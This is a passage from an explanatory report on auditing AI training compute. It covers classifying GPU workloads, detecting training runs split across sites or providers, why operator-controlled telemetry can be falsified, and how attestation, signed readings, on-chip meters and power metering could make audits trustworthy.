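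The rollout chips may still behave differently from chips that serve customers. Problems are sent out in batches, so many chips start work together, and those that finish early wait for the longest answers. In one job on 64 GPUs, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Once the batch is done, new weights arrive and the chips start again. An auditor might be able to recognise this pattern, especially the regular delivery of weights, which serving a finished model doesn't require. But some newer systems keep generating answers while the weights change, which would make the pattern less clear. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their kinds of training, so their 98.2% is weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle it.

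The usual definitions of training and inference don't fit rollouts either, because rollouts don't change the weights themselves or run a finished model for its users. The law is a little clearer, since California's law counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total computing, and the European Commission's guidelines count computing that produces training data which isn't publicly accessible. It is therefore sensible to classify the whole job as training, including the chips that only generate answers. The auditor then has to find out which chips belong to the job, and the chips' individual readings may not be enough for that.

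The amount of computing is also easy to misjudge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides it into rollouts, updates and scoring. Scoring can be negligible, as in the first stage of the Cantonese project, where it took about 11 seconds over 150 rounds. The time spent on rollouts and updates is a poor guide to how much arithmetic each involves, because chips generate text so inefficiently.

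Suppose one of the operator's jobs spends 85% of its time on rollouts and 15% on updates, and learns once from every token it generates. Learning from a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed during updates, their average over the whole job is:

Updates: 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

Rollouts: 0.06 ÷ 3 = 0.02

Average utilisation: 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, or 8%

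This is within the 5–20% range that the research group Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for the first and largest phase of training. An auditor who labelled the job as training and assumed the usual 40% would overestimate its compute by a factor of five. Measuring tensor activity would avoid most of that error.

An auditor who counted only the updates would miss the rollouts, which are a quarter of the arithmetic in this example. Many jobs discard some of their answers, which makes the rollouts' share larger. If a job generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, rollouts account for 10/13, or 77%, of its arithmetic, and an auditor who classified them as inference would miss that much of the compute.

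## Adding up readings across a data centre and across providers

One of the invented operator's chips would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a compute threshold always concerns a group of chips working together. An auditor who has labelled every chip as idle, inference or training still has to work out which ones belong to the same run, including any that only generate answers for reinforcement learning. The auditor then has to add up their computation.

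### Signs of a large run

A large training run keeps the same chips busy day and night for weeks, whereas chatbot traffic usually rises and falls with its users' day. A steady load is therefore a reason to look closer, but it is weak evidence of training because a service with customers in every time zone can also have one.

Pauses are better evidence. In ordinary training, all the chips have to finish a step before any of them can start the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) points out that one failed or slow chip can therefore stall the whole cluster. Its simulations assume a harsh failure rate of one interruption per chip per year. At that rate, a run on 3,000 chips would stop about every three hours, or nearly 250 times a month. Even at a tenth of that rate, it would stop about 25 times a month.

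When one server handling customer requests fails, most of the others keep running. So if 3,000 chips repeatedly stop and restart within seconds of one another, they are almost certainly working on one job. A single shared stop is weak evidence, because a power or network fault can also halt unrelated jobs.

Looking at groups of chips also helps identify the classifier's false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 3.06% of chips at random, the chance of it flagging all eight chips in a given server would be less than one in a trillion. Chips in a server often run the same program, so the real chance is much higher. But a few hundred flags scattered over 1,500 servers would still look different from 3,000 flagged chips that pause at the same time.

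Traffic between servers may be the strongest sign. Scher and Thiergart worked out how strong, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta did most of the training with groups of 128 H100s, each working on different examples with its own copy of the model. After every step, which took about 6.2 seconds, the groups had to combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. At two bytes per parameter, each group would send and receive:

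405 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 810 GB per step

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction

A group that serves the same model exchanges only text with the outside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 chips could read about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token:

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic between groups as inference does. This estimate is rough, partly because it extrapolates from a test on 16 chips, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

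### Capping the traffic

Scher and Thiergart would use this gap to prevent large runs as well as detect them. They propose limiting traffic between a group of 128 chips and anything outside it to 1 megabit (125 KB) per second. Inference fits under that cap, but an ordinary training step would take 75 days because it has to send 810 GB.

Loading the finished model onto the chips would take just as long. The proposal therefore includes a switch that allows fast traffic occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, while inspectors and cameras check the switch's position. Cheating during these openings looks hard, because a group could take nearly 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, and its copy of the model would probably have drifted too far from the others to combine well with them.

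The cap is also low enough to limit some cleverer methods of cheating. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a developer could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often. That would reduce the bandwidth needed to about 13 MB per second, still 100 times more than the cap allows. They also considered giving each group a few of the model's layers, so the groups would pass intermediate results along a chain instead of exchanging gradients. Even with 100-fold compression, this would process only about 1,250 tokens a second, roughly 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

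The cap burdens honest operators, since it may be too low for images and video. It also needs physical security, because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's connection could be enough for some distributed training. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each group in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues describe another approach, using encrypted links between chips to verify which ones are connected and possibly limit how many are.

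A capped group could still generate text for another model to learn from. It would be less useful for reinforcement learning, because it would need to receive new weights every round.

### Training with little communication

The main objection to relying on traffic is that training no longer needs as much of it. In 2023 researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

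*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own distant clusters from communities that pool chips over the internet with nobody in overall control. Both groups have made progress since then.

In *Covenant-72B*, a community project, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, typically with eight B200 chips each. They computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. By the parameters-and-tokens rule, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports distributed training at the hundred-billion-parameter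 scale.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across its own sites in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for ordinary training.

None of these runs would be feasible under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second. A compressed update in the Covenant run was about 2 GB, which would take more than four hours to upload at that speed, after only 20 minutes of computing. Each participant would then have to download the others' updates. Google's links were at least 2,000 times faster than the cap. But a looser cap, such as the 1 gigabit per second of an ordinary office network cable, would probably fail to prevent such runs.

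Without a cap, the difficulty of an auditor's job depends on the training method. The Covenant run paused for about 70 seconds every 21 minutes, which ordinary telemetry would show much more clearly than the one-second cycle of conventional training. Google's newer method removes that clue because its groups of chips keep computing while they exchange updates in the background. A fault in one group also doesn't stop the others. An auditor might therefore see eight medium-sized runs, each with pauses shared only among its own chips, and need to examine the traffic between them to find that they were training one model.

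How urgently auditors need to combine readings across sites depends on who is splitting the training run. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that their organisers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A company with several large sites already has the chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Exempting small data centres from audits would make splitting runs more attractive. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement between governments may have to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

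### Runs split among providers

A customer can also hide the size of a training run by splitting it across chips rented from several cloud providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with structuring in finance, where people break up a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. The pieces can run one after another, each starting from the partly trained weights left by the last, or at the same time while exchanging updates.

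Seferis and Fist propose that each provider check its own jobs against three limits: the total operations the chips could have performed, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. The provider would classify a job that reaches all three limits as training, and a job that reaches one or two as potentially training. For a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, because small jobs may be parts of a larger one.

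The providers then share the results with each other or with a regulator, using customer codes instead of names if necessary. For each customer, the regulator adds up the flagged jobs that followed one another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, it inspects the customer.

Suppose a customer rents 800 chips from each of ten providers, all with the same speed as the invented operator's. Together they could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 362 days, but each provider would see only a tenth of the work. Under this scheme, each provider would flag its share within about 15 days, when 800 chips at peak speed could have performed 10^24 FLOP. Slowing the chips down wouldn't delay the flag, because the limit is based on what they could have done.

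The speed limit would catch the customer even sooner. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years, by which time the model would no longer be at the frontier. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second. The ten groups' combined peak speed is eight times that.

This method depends on knowing which customers share an owner. If one owner rents chips through ten shell companies, the method produces ten separate totals unless the providers' identity checks find the common owner. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that these providers will share data across borders, which they regard as mainly a political problem.

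The traffic between the pieces might expose the connection. Seferis and Fist argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction in this traffic would leave a noticeable exchange at regular intervals, and that a training job normally has little reason to communicate with the outside world. The regularity seems more useful than the amount, because an upload of 2 GB every 21 minutes, as in the Covenant run, is not unusual for a cloud customer. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails in one case, when the pieces exchange almost no data. A developer might train separate parts of a model independently and combine them at the end, though nobody had shown that this worked at frontier scale.

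The scheme would also flag a lot of honest work. At peak speed, the operator's 12,000 running chips could perform 10^24 operations in 23 hours, so a large chatbot service would exceed at least one limit every day. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because few companies operate at this scale. That is reasonable if the auditor uses the flags only to choose whom to investigate, then uses finer readings to find out what the chips were doing.

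### One month of readings

Suppose the auditor has 30 days of readings from the operator's 12,000 running chips. It finds 3,000 that pause together, exchange heavy traffic and look like training to the classifier. Their tensor activity and clock speed put average FLOP utilisation at 40%. The usual formula gives:

3,000 chips × 2,592,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under a third of the EU's threshold. The table changes one assumption at a time.

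| Source of uncertainty | Range tested | Monthly total, in units of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Chips were idle, or working as usual, for the missing 2% of the month | 3.0–3.1 |
| Number of chips in the run | 2,900 to 3,100 | 3.0–3.2 |
| Utilisation, with tensor readings | 38% to 42% | 3.0–3.3 |
| Utilisation, without tensor readings | 20% to 50% | 1.6–3.9 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.1–6.2 |
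| Purpose of the other 9,000 running chips | Serving customers, or generating training data | 3.1–7.8 |
| The 8,000 chips declared as stored | In boxes, or training all month | 3.1–11.4 |

If the auditor has tensor readings, the total stays between 2.8 and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP even if the first three measurement errors all push it in the same direction. That range is about 10% either side of the estimate, well within the European Commission's 30% margin. The two-point error in utilisation comes from controlled tests, so the range for a real job could be somewhat wider. Without tensor readings, the auditor must guess the utilisation, and the highest plausible total is more than twice the lowest.

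An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same tensor activity could represent twice as much computing, depending on the number format. The auditor can find out which format was used by asking for the training settings, if it can confirm the answer.

The row for the other 9,000 chips is based on an assumed speed of 20% of peak, the figure Scher and Thiergart use to illustrate inference. These chips' work counts towards the total only if they were generating private training data for the new model.

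The largest uncertainty is whether the 8,000 stored chips are really idle. If they all trained at 40% utilisation for 30 days, they would add 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and take the operator past the EU's threshold. Better sensors on the other 12,000 chips would not reduce this uncertainty. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore check the warehouse before trying to cut the error in a utilisation estimate from 10% to 5%.

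### Comparing the total with declared jobs

Suppose the operator now admits to one training job. Its records say that 3,000 chips spent the month training a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. The auditor can check that against the hardware estimate:

6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The declared 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP is about a third less than the 3.1 × 10^24 in the readings, but the operator may still be honest, because the readings include calculations repeated to save memory. Repeating every forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic and brings the declared job to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, at the bottom of the auditor's range. Since developers may leave out repeated calculations, 2.1 × 10^24 could be the correct legal figure. The auditor should ask how much work the job repeated, both to save memory and after failures. If the operator says it repeated none, around 10^24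 FLOP needs another explanation.

The auditor can also compare the chip-hours available with those in the job records. The 12,000 chips provide 8.64 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records show 2.16 million for training, 6.2 million for serving customers and 0.2 million for repairs and idle time, 80,000 are unexplained. At 40% utilisation, an operator that diverted that many every month would need more than seven years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

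A small number of unexplained hours is reassuring only if the other hours are labelled correctly, because the 6.2 million hours labelled as serving could include far more training than the 80,000 unexplained ones. With the temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart suggest, inspectors could collect verified examples of readings from declared jobs, and check the code again if later readings didn't match. A few popular models probably account for most of the serving, so a fairly small set of examples could cover most of the chips.

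A capable operator might still make a training job resemble one of the examples. Scher and Thiergart think a government could, for instance, reduce utilisation from 40% to the 20% they assume for inference. For the 3,000-chip run, that would double the time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, from 96 days to 193, which a determined government might accept.

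## Why an operator's own telemetry is not proof, and what would make it so

The auditor's estimate of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the month depends on the readings being true, but an operator that owns its chips also runs the software that collects the readings. Nvidia's chips can sign a hard-to-forge statement about their identity and firmware. Nvidia's documentation does not describe a similar signature for power or utilisation readings.

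### From the sensor to the auditor

Suppose the operator uses Fleet Intelligence to report the power draw of one chip. A sensor on the circuit board measures the power, and the chip's firmware makes the reading available to the driver, the software through which the server controls the chip. The NVML library gets the reading from the driver. In Nvidia's diagram of the system, Data Center GPU Manager then passes readings to the agent. The agent sends them over the internet to Nvidia's service, and the auditor gets them from Nvidia or from the operator.

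| Link | Who makes it | Who controls it when the operator owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensor and circuit board | Nvidia and its suppliers | The operator, which has physical access |
| Chip firmware | Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia, because the chip checks for Nvidia's signature before running it |
| Driver, NVML and Data Center GPU Manager | Nvidia | The operator, which runs the server's operating system |
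| Monitoring agent | Nvidia | The operator, which installs it and chooses its settings |
| Network | Many companies | The operator, as far as its own internet connection |
| Monitoring service | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Auditor's server | The auditor's suppliers | The auditor |

With rented chips, the cloud provider controls the middle of this chain, so its readings are much better evidence about a customer than an owner's readings are about the owner.

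The agent's settings matter even if nobody cheats. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent by default checks the server and sends the results once a minute. The operator can change the interval to between one second and 24 hours, choose which groups of counters the agent collects, and leave the measurements out of its messages. These are reasonable options in a tool that customers install for their own benefit. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used one reading a second, so an auditor using it would have to specify the settings and keep checking that the operator hadn't changed them.

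The readings travel over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use. NVIDIA's *Usage* adds that the agent uses an access token, received when the operator enrols the server, to prove that it may send them. The encryption stops a stranger from altering a message on its way to Nvidia. However, the token sits on the operator's server, so it shows only that the sender had access to an enrolled machine. It doesn't show whether a chip took the reading or which chip it was.

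### False readings and honest faults

A report can fail in four ways, and each has an innocent version that may look much the same to the auditor.

| Failure | What the auditor gets | An honest event that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No readings for some chips or hours | A crashed agent, a network fault or a chip under repair |
| Alteration | Numbers that differ from what the chip measured | A faulty sensor or a software bug |
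| Replay | Old, genuine readings presented as current | A delayed message, a server clock that is wrong or a very steady workload |
| Misattribution | Genuine readings from a different chip | A list of chips that nobody updated after a repair |

Unintended gaps in the telemetry will be common across 1,500 servers. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that if Data Center GPU Manager is unavailable, the parts of the agent that depend on it degrade, while others can keep running. By default, the agent retries a failed message up to three times. Each new message covers only the previous minute, so an hour-long network fault would presumably leave an hour missing from NVIDIA's records. The server keeps a copy for 24 hours, so an auditor who asked within a day might recover the missing readings, but only from the operator's machine.

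An auditor can limit the damage from gaps by counting every missing chip-hour as training, regardless of who is to blame. If 2% of the readings from the 12,000 running chips are missing over 30 days, the gaps total 172,800 chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so an operator that trained only during the gaps would need more than three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule also gives an honest operator a reason to repair its agents quickly, but it doesn't address false readings that arrive on time.

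### Why a better classifier can't repair false readings

Suppose an operator trains a model on 3,000 chips but, in place of their readings, sends the auditor genuine readings from chips serving customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false positive rate of 3.06%, so it would flag about 92 of the 3,000 as training. Those flags would all be errors, because the substituted readings do show inference. A perfect classifier would flag none, so improving the classifier would make this fraud slightly harder to detect.

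More counters or longer records from the same source wouldn't help either. If a training chip and a serving chip send the auditor identical records, any classifier has to give them the same label.

Checks for contradictions, such as high power draw with no arithmetic being done, catch carelessly faked readings. But genuine readings from another chip or another day would pass these checks, because they describe something that really happened. The auditor has to protect the readings from tampering, or compare them with something the operator doesn't control, such as an independent power meter.

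### What attestation proves

Attestation protects one part of the chain fairly well. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how it works on the H100 from patents, presentations, open-source code and their own experiments. Each chip gets a unique secret key burned into its silicon during manufacture. According to Nvidia's patents, only a security processor inside the chip can read this key. The chip derives another key from the same built-in identity and uses it to sign reports.

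A check goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number for use only once.
2. The chip produces measurements of its firmware and settings. (A measurement here is a digital fingerprint of code or data, not a sensor reading.) It adds the nonce and signs the result.
3. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate that leads back to Nvidia, and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificate.
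4. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware.

The nonce prevents replay because an old report would contain the wrong number. The final comparison is necessary because a signature on the firmware shows only that Nvidia wrote it. Gu and colleagues note that genuine firmware can still contain a security flaw or can be a version that Nvidia has since withdrawn.

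A pass shows that a genuine chip is running known firmware in an approved configuration. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the result can contain, including the chip's model and unique identity, its driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot is on, debugging is enabled and the nonce matched. An optional entry identifies the chip's physical connections to NVSwitches, the switches that link GPUs together. That could help an auditor work out which chips can train together, but it doesn't show whether any data passed between them. No entry gives power draw, utilisation, memory use or the number of operations performed.

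All four chips in the operator's hour-long records could therefore get the same pass, although one was empty and another trained for 40 minutes.

A failed attestation check can also be misleading. Some Nvidia chips can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working normally. Nvidia warned that this repair changes the attestation measurements on Hopper chips, and that older drivers didn't recognise the change as legitimate. The chips then failed attestation although nobody had tampered with them. An auditor should follow up a failed check, but shouldn't treat it as proof of cheating.

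Nvidia designed attestation on the H100 as part of confidential computing, which lets a cloud customer run private work on somebody else's machine. The design assumes that the machine's owner may be hostile and protects the customer's data and code. But in an audit of a company that uses its own chips, the owner and the user are the same party, and the auditor is an outsider trying to learn about the work. The design also does not try to stop an owner from switching a chip off or disconnecting it. Gu and colleagues explain that attacks on availability are out of scope. That exclusion makes sense for protecting secrets, but it leaves a large gap in an audit.

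### What Fleet Intelligence signs

Fleet Intelligence handles attestation and usage readings separately. In NVIDIA's daily attestation check, the chip's signatures cover its identity, firmware and configuration. Usage readings go out every minute through the encrypted connection with the access token. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe any chip signature on those readings, or anything that ties a particular power figure to the chip that passed the daily check.

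Nvidia does sign one kind of report, an inventory of a customer's machines. Its *CLI guide* shows how the customer can download the inventory as a signed file and later check the signature with a public key. An auditor who received the file from the operator could therefore detect any edits made after signing. But the signature doesn't show whether the inventory was complete when it was signed. If the operator enrolled 12,000 chips and left out 8,000, the file would list only 12,000 and its signature would still be valid.

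Attestation still improves the evidence. If the chip is genuine and its firmware is sound, the counters probably start out correct, and any falsification has to happen in the driver or later. The auditor then needs a way to receive the values without the operator's software changing them.

### Three conditions for trustworthy readings

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that an audit would need besides the classifier: a protected path from the counter, signed and fresh messages, and verified monitoring software.

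The monitoring program has to read the counters from a source that the operator's software can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a protected area at the boundary of the chip's firmware, or a path made entirely of firmware that the chip verifies at startup.

Much of the technology needed to sign telemetry exists as of 2026. The H100 has signed firmware, a secret key and several small security processors. In confidential mode, it can also encrypt messages between its firmware and the driver. It still lacks firmware that reads the usage counters and signs the values before they reach the driver. Nvidia might be able to add this to chips it has already sold, since it writes the firmware and the chips can already sign reports. But it hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to know whether the signing processor can reach the counters.

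Firmware can't protect the power sensor, though, because the sensor is on the circuit board, where someone with physical access could tamper with it. Protecting it would probably take a redesigned board or a sensor inside the chip's package. Tensor activity is easier to protect because the chip counts it internally. An auditor with signed readings of both might therefore trust tensor activity more, even though power is the more useful of the basic counters today.

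The chip, or something equally hard to tamper with, has to sign each batch of readings with a key rooted in hardware. Each batch also has to include a nonce from the auditor, so that the operator can't pass off last month's readings as today's. Firmware attestation already works this way.

The number of signatures seems manageable. If each of the operator's 12,000 running chips signed a batch of 60 one-second readings every minute, the auditor would need to check 200 signatures a second, which one ordinary server could do. If the batches were numbered, the auditor could also tell when any were missing. As with the protected path, existing chips might need only new firmware, if their security processors can sign often enough.

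Signing telemetry doesn't stop an operator from withholding it, so the auditor would still need a rule for missing batches, such as counting the hours they would have covered as training.

Rahman and Tajdari want the auditor to have proof of exactly which monitoring program, including its classifier, is running. Otherwise the operator could substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

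Many servers can already provide part of this proof because they contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that stores fingerprints of the software loaded at start-up. NVIDIA describes how a TPM signs this record so that an outside verifier can compare it with approved values. The record would also have to cover the monitoring agent, and the auditor would need some assurance that nobody changed the agent afterwards. These requirements mostly involve software and server set-up, so they shouldn't require new AI chips.

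The agent's published source code doesn't provide the same assurance, because it doesn't show which version the operator is running. NVIDIA (2026) also explains how to build the agent, so the operator can make its own version.

If the chips signed their own readings, the auditor could run the classifier on its own server, and the agent would only carry messages. The agent could still lose messages, but it couldn't change one without invalidating the signature. This would also hide the classifier's details from the operator, but all the detailed readings would leave the operator's site. Verified software on site matters more if the operator agrees to send only the classifier's conclusions.

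### Meters built into the chip

Even with signed readings, the auditor would still depend on a continuous stream of messages. A meter inside the chip could instead keep a running total, as an electricity meter does.

O'Gara and colleagues developed their proposals from a workshop in August 2024 that brought together specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They argue that mechanisms built into chips could give an auditor verifiable reports of the amount of computing used, without revealing the developer's data or model. Among the possible components they list:

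- secure meters, which measure use
- monotonic counters, which can go up but never down
- secure memory and real-time clocks
- tamper-proofing and a secure power source

A meter that never goes down would be especially useful for checking idle stock. Suppose an inspector reads the meters on the 8,000 stored chips in January and again the following January. A chip that trained all year at 40% of peak speed would show an increase of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and a chip that stayed in its box would show none. If all 8,000 had trained, the combined increase would be about 10^26 operations. The inspector wouldn't need a network connection to the chips between readings, only enough power to read the meters at the end.

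A total wouldn't distinguish training from inference, so the auditor would still need a record of how activity on the 12,000 running chips changed over time, or verified information about their jobs.

Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design called flexHEGs, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor the chip's use. The rules the processor checks could change without new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining such hardware with readings from the chip, the cluster and the whole building. An operator could then no longer escape detection by changing software alone.

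O'Gara and colleagues also discuss offline licensing, in which a chip runs only if it has a valid licence. An auditor could make each new licence depend on the latest meter reading, so a chip that stopped reporting would eventually stop working. This would enforce reporting far more strongly than signatures can, but it would also give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down a data centre.

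None of this would help much with chips that operators already own. An update might add signatures to some of them, but it can't add a tamper-proof meter or enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues argue that because hardware takes a long time to change, research has to start before governments need the results. They also say the protections may have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state, and that a scheme has to work with many chip and cluster designs. Even if Nvidia built a secure meter into its next generation of chips, an auditor would have to deal with older ones like the invented operator's 20,000 for years.

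### Doubts about secure hardware

Some researchers doubt any of these protections would hold against a determined owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. The H100 has no sealed log, its firmware is closed to outside inspection, and a server with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

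Monfared and colleagues are also sceptical of secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor in which a monitoring program might run. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves by exploiting design flaws and by deliberately causing faults. Monfared and colleagues also cite work that broke Nvidia's confidential mode in practice at low cost. They say that even when a server and a GPU both use that mode, nobody can assume that the system accounts correctly for how the chip is used. They therefore try to infer use without trusting the hardware, by timing tasks that an outsider sets for the chip.

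Rahman and Tajdari reply that the two approaches complement each other. Monfared and colleagues look for signals that remain informative when an auditor can't trust the counters, while Rahman and Tajdari show how much the counters could reveal if hardware protected them. That is a fair description, but it doesn't answer the objection to enclaves. Rahman and Tajdari leave it as the next problem for hardware security researchers, asking, "Can we build the matching HEM?" (An HEM is a hardware-enabled mechanism.)

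The threat model for confidential computing excludes attacks that open a chip's package to tap the connections inside, because its designers consider them highly impractical. That may well be true for a dishonest employee at a cloud company, but it is less convincing for a government that owns the chips, has a good laboratory and can take as long as it likes.

Physical tampering is harder to hide when it involves many chips. To hide a run on 3,000 of its 12,000 running chips this way, the operator would have to alter all 3,000. An inspector who picked 20 of the 12,000 at random would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one altered chip, and could catch the operator if the tampering left visible traces. A software flaw is more dangerous because it could work on every chip with the same firmware and leave nothing for the inspector to see. The auditor would then depend on somebody discovering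 the flaw and on the operator installing the fix.

Imperfect protection could still deter the covert adversary that Shavit describes, which cheats only if it can appear to comply. Secure hardware would probably be good enough for auditing most companies, since exposure would harm them, but a treaty between rival governments shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Who should hold the signing keys

A signature is only as trustworthy as the people who control the keys behind it. The key that signs the readings should be inside the chip so that the operator can't extract or copy it. Nvidia currently controls most of the rest of the verification process. It signs the firmware and, according to its terms for confidential computing, also issues certificates, publishes the approved reference values and runs the service that returns a signed pass or fail.

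Other companies' checks can depend on Nvidia too. Intel's verification service checks the protected environment on Intel's processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns no result at all.

Relying on Nvidia for attestation is convenient and probably acceptable for finding smuggled chips. It is less suitable for a usage audit, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies under audit and a government could pressure it. The firmware key is the most sensitive. Whoever controlled both that key and the reference values could approve firmware that under-reported use, and every chip running it would pass attestation. Nvidia could also revoke a certificate by mistake and make an honest operator's genuine chip look suspect, so operators would need a way to appeal.

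An auditor could rely less on Nvidia without new chips. It could check the signed evidence itself instead of accepting Nvidia's verdict, and keep its own list of approved firmware. Nvidia would let the auditor's experts inspect the code for each new version, and the auditor would accept only chips running versions that had passed inspection. Nvidia would still sign the firmware, but it could no longer change what an accepted chip reports without the auditor noticing.

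Each side in a treaty would want that right of inspection, and might also want a veto over which firmware can run. A chip that required signatures from both sides would give each side that veto, but today's chips check for Nvidia's signature and would probably need new hardware to require a second. The parties would also have to trust the factory. If a manufacturer kept copies of the secret keys it put into its chips, it could use them to forge the chips' reports, so inspectors might have to watch the keys being installed or insist on chips that generate their own.

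## Checking reports against measurements the operator does not control

An auditor that can't get signed readings, or doesn't trust whoever holds the signing keys, can take its own measurements. It can meter the electricity going into the servers, clamp a probe to a chip's power cable, time chips on set tasks, or record network traffic. An operator that sends false readings then has to make them agree with measurements it can't edit.

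### Electricity at the wall

For 49 of their workloads, Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with one Nvidia gaming chip into a smart plug, a cheap household device that measures power at the wall. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings, one from the chip and one from the plug, typically less than a tenth of a second apart.

Thirteen of the workloads involved no disguise, and their readings roughly followed a straight line:

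wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported chip power + 76 watts

The 76 watts is the power used by the rest of the computer. The line's predictions were typically off by about 38 watts. The true slope should be slightly above 1 because power supplies waste some electricity, but 0.97 is close enough to show that the chip's sensor was tracking real changes in power.

An error of 38 watts is small compared with the gap that a serious false report would create. Suppose an H100 is training at 620 watts while the operator sends 300-watt readings from a chip that is serving customers. A meter on the training machine would show about 320 watts more than expected from the reported readings.

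The other 36 workloads were disguised training. Some of the disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, so the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80. The AI chip's counters can't measure this extra work, so a wall meter can provide evidence of a disguise even when every chip reading is genuine.

This result comes from one desktop computer, and the power draw of a server with eight chips and powerful fans may be harder to predict. The check also fails if the false readings show the right amount of power, for example because they were recorded on a chip processing long prompts.

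### What the whole site should draw

Metering racks or the whole building is more practical than metering 1,500 servers individually. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the figures needed to estimate a site's power. An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and in practice draws about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip including processors, memory and fans. Cooling adds 30% to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also uses about 1 kilowatt per chip.

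For the invented operator, with every active chip working hard, this gives:

| Active chips | Servers alone | With 30% for cooling | With 60% | With 110% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 12 MW | 15.6 MW | 19.2 MW | 25.2 MW |
| 20,000 | 20 MW | 26 MW | 32 MW | 42 MW |

If the 8,000 chips reported to be in storage were working in the same building, they would add about 12.8 megawatts to its load, with 60% added for cooling. Meter error could hardly hide that increase. Parshall lists 0.5% as a common accuracy class for billing meters, which at 19.2 megawatts is an error of 96 kilowatts, or the power used by about 60 working chips.

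The auditor's main problem is not knowing how much power goes to cooling. The power needed for 12,000 chips varies by 9.6 megawatts between the lowest and highest cooling figures, enough to run 6,000 more chips if cooling adds 60% to their power use. An auditor who knows only the site's total power can therefore rule out 8,000 hidden chips but not 3,000.

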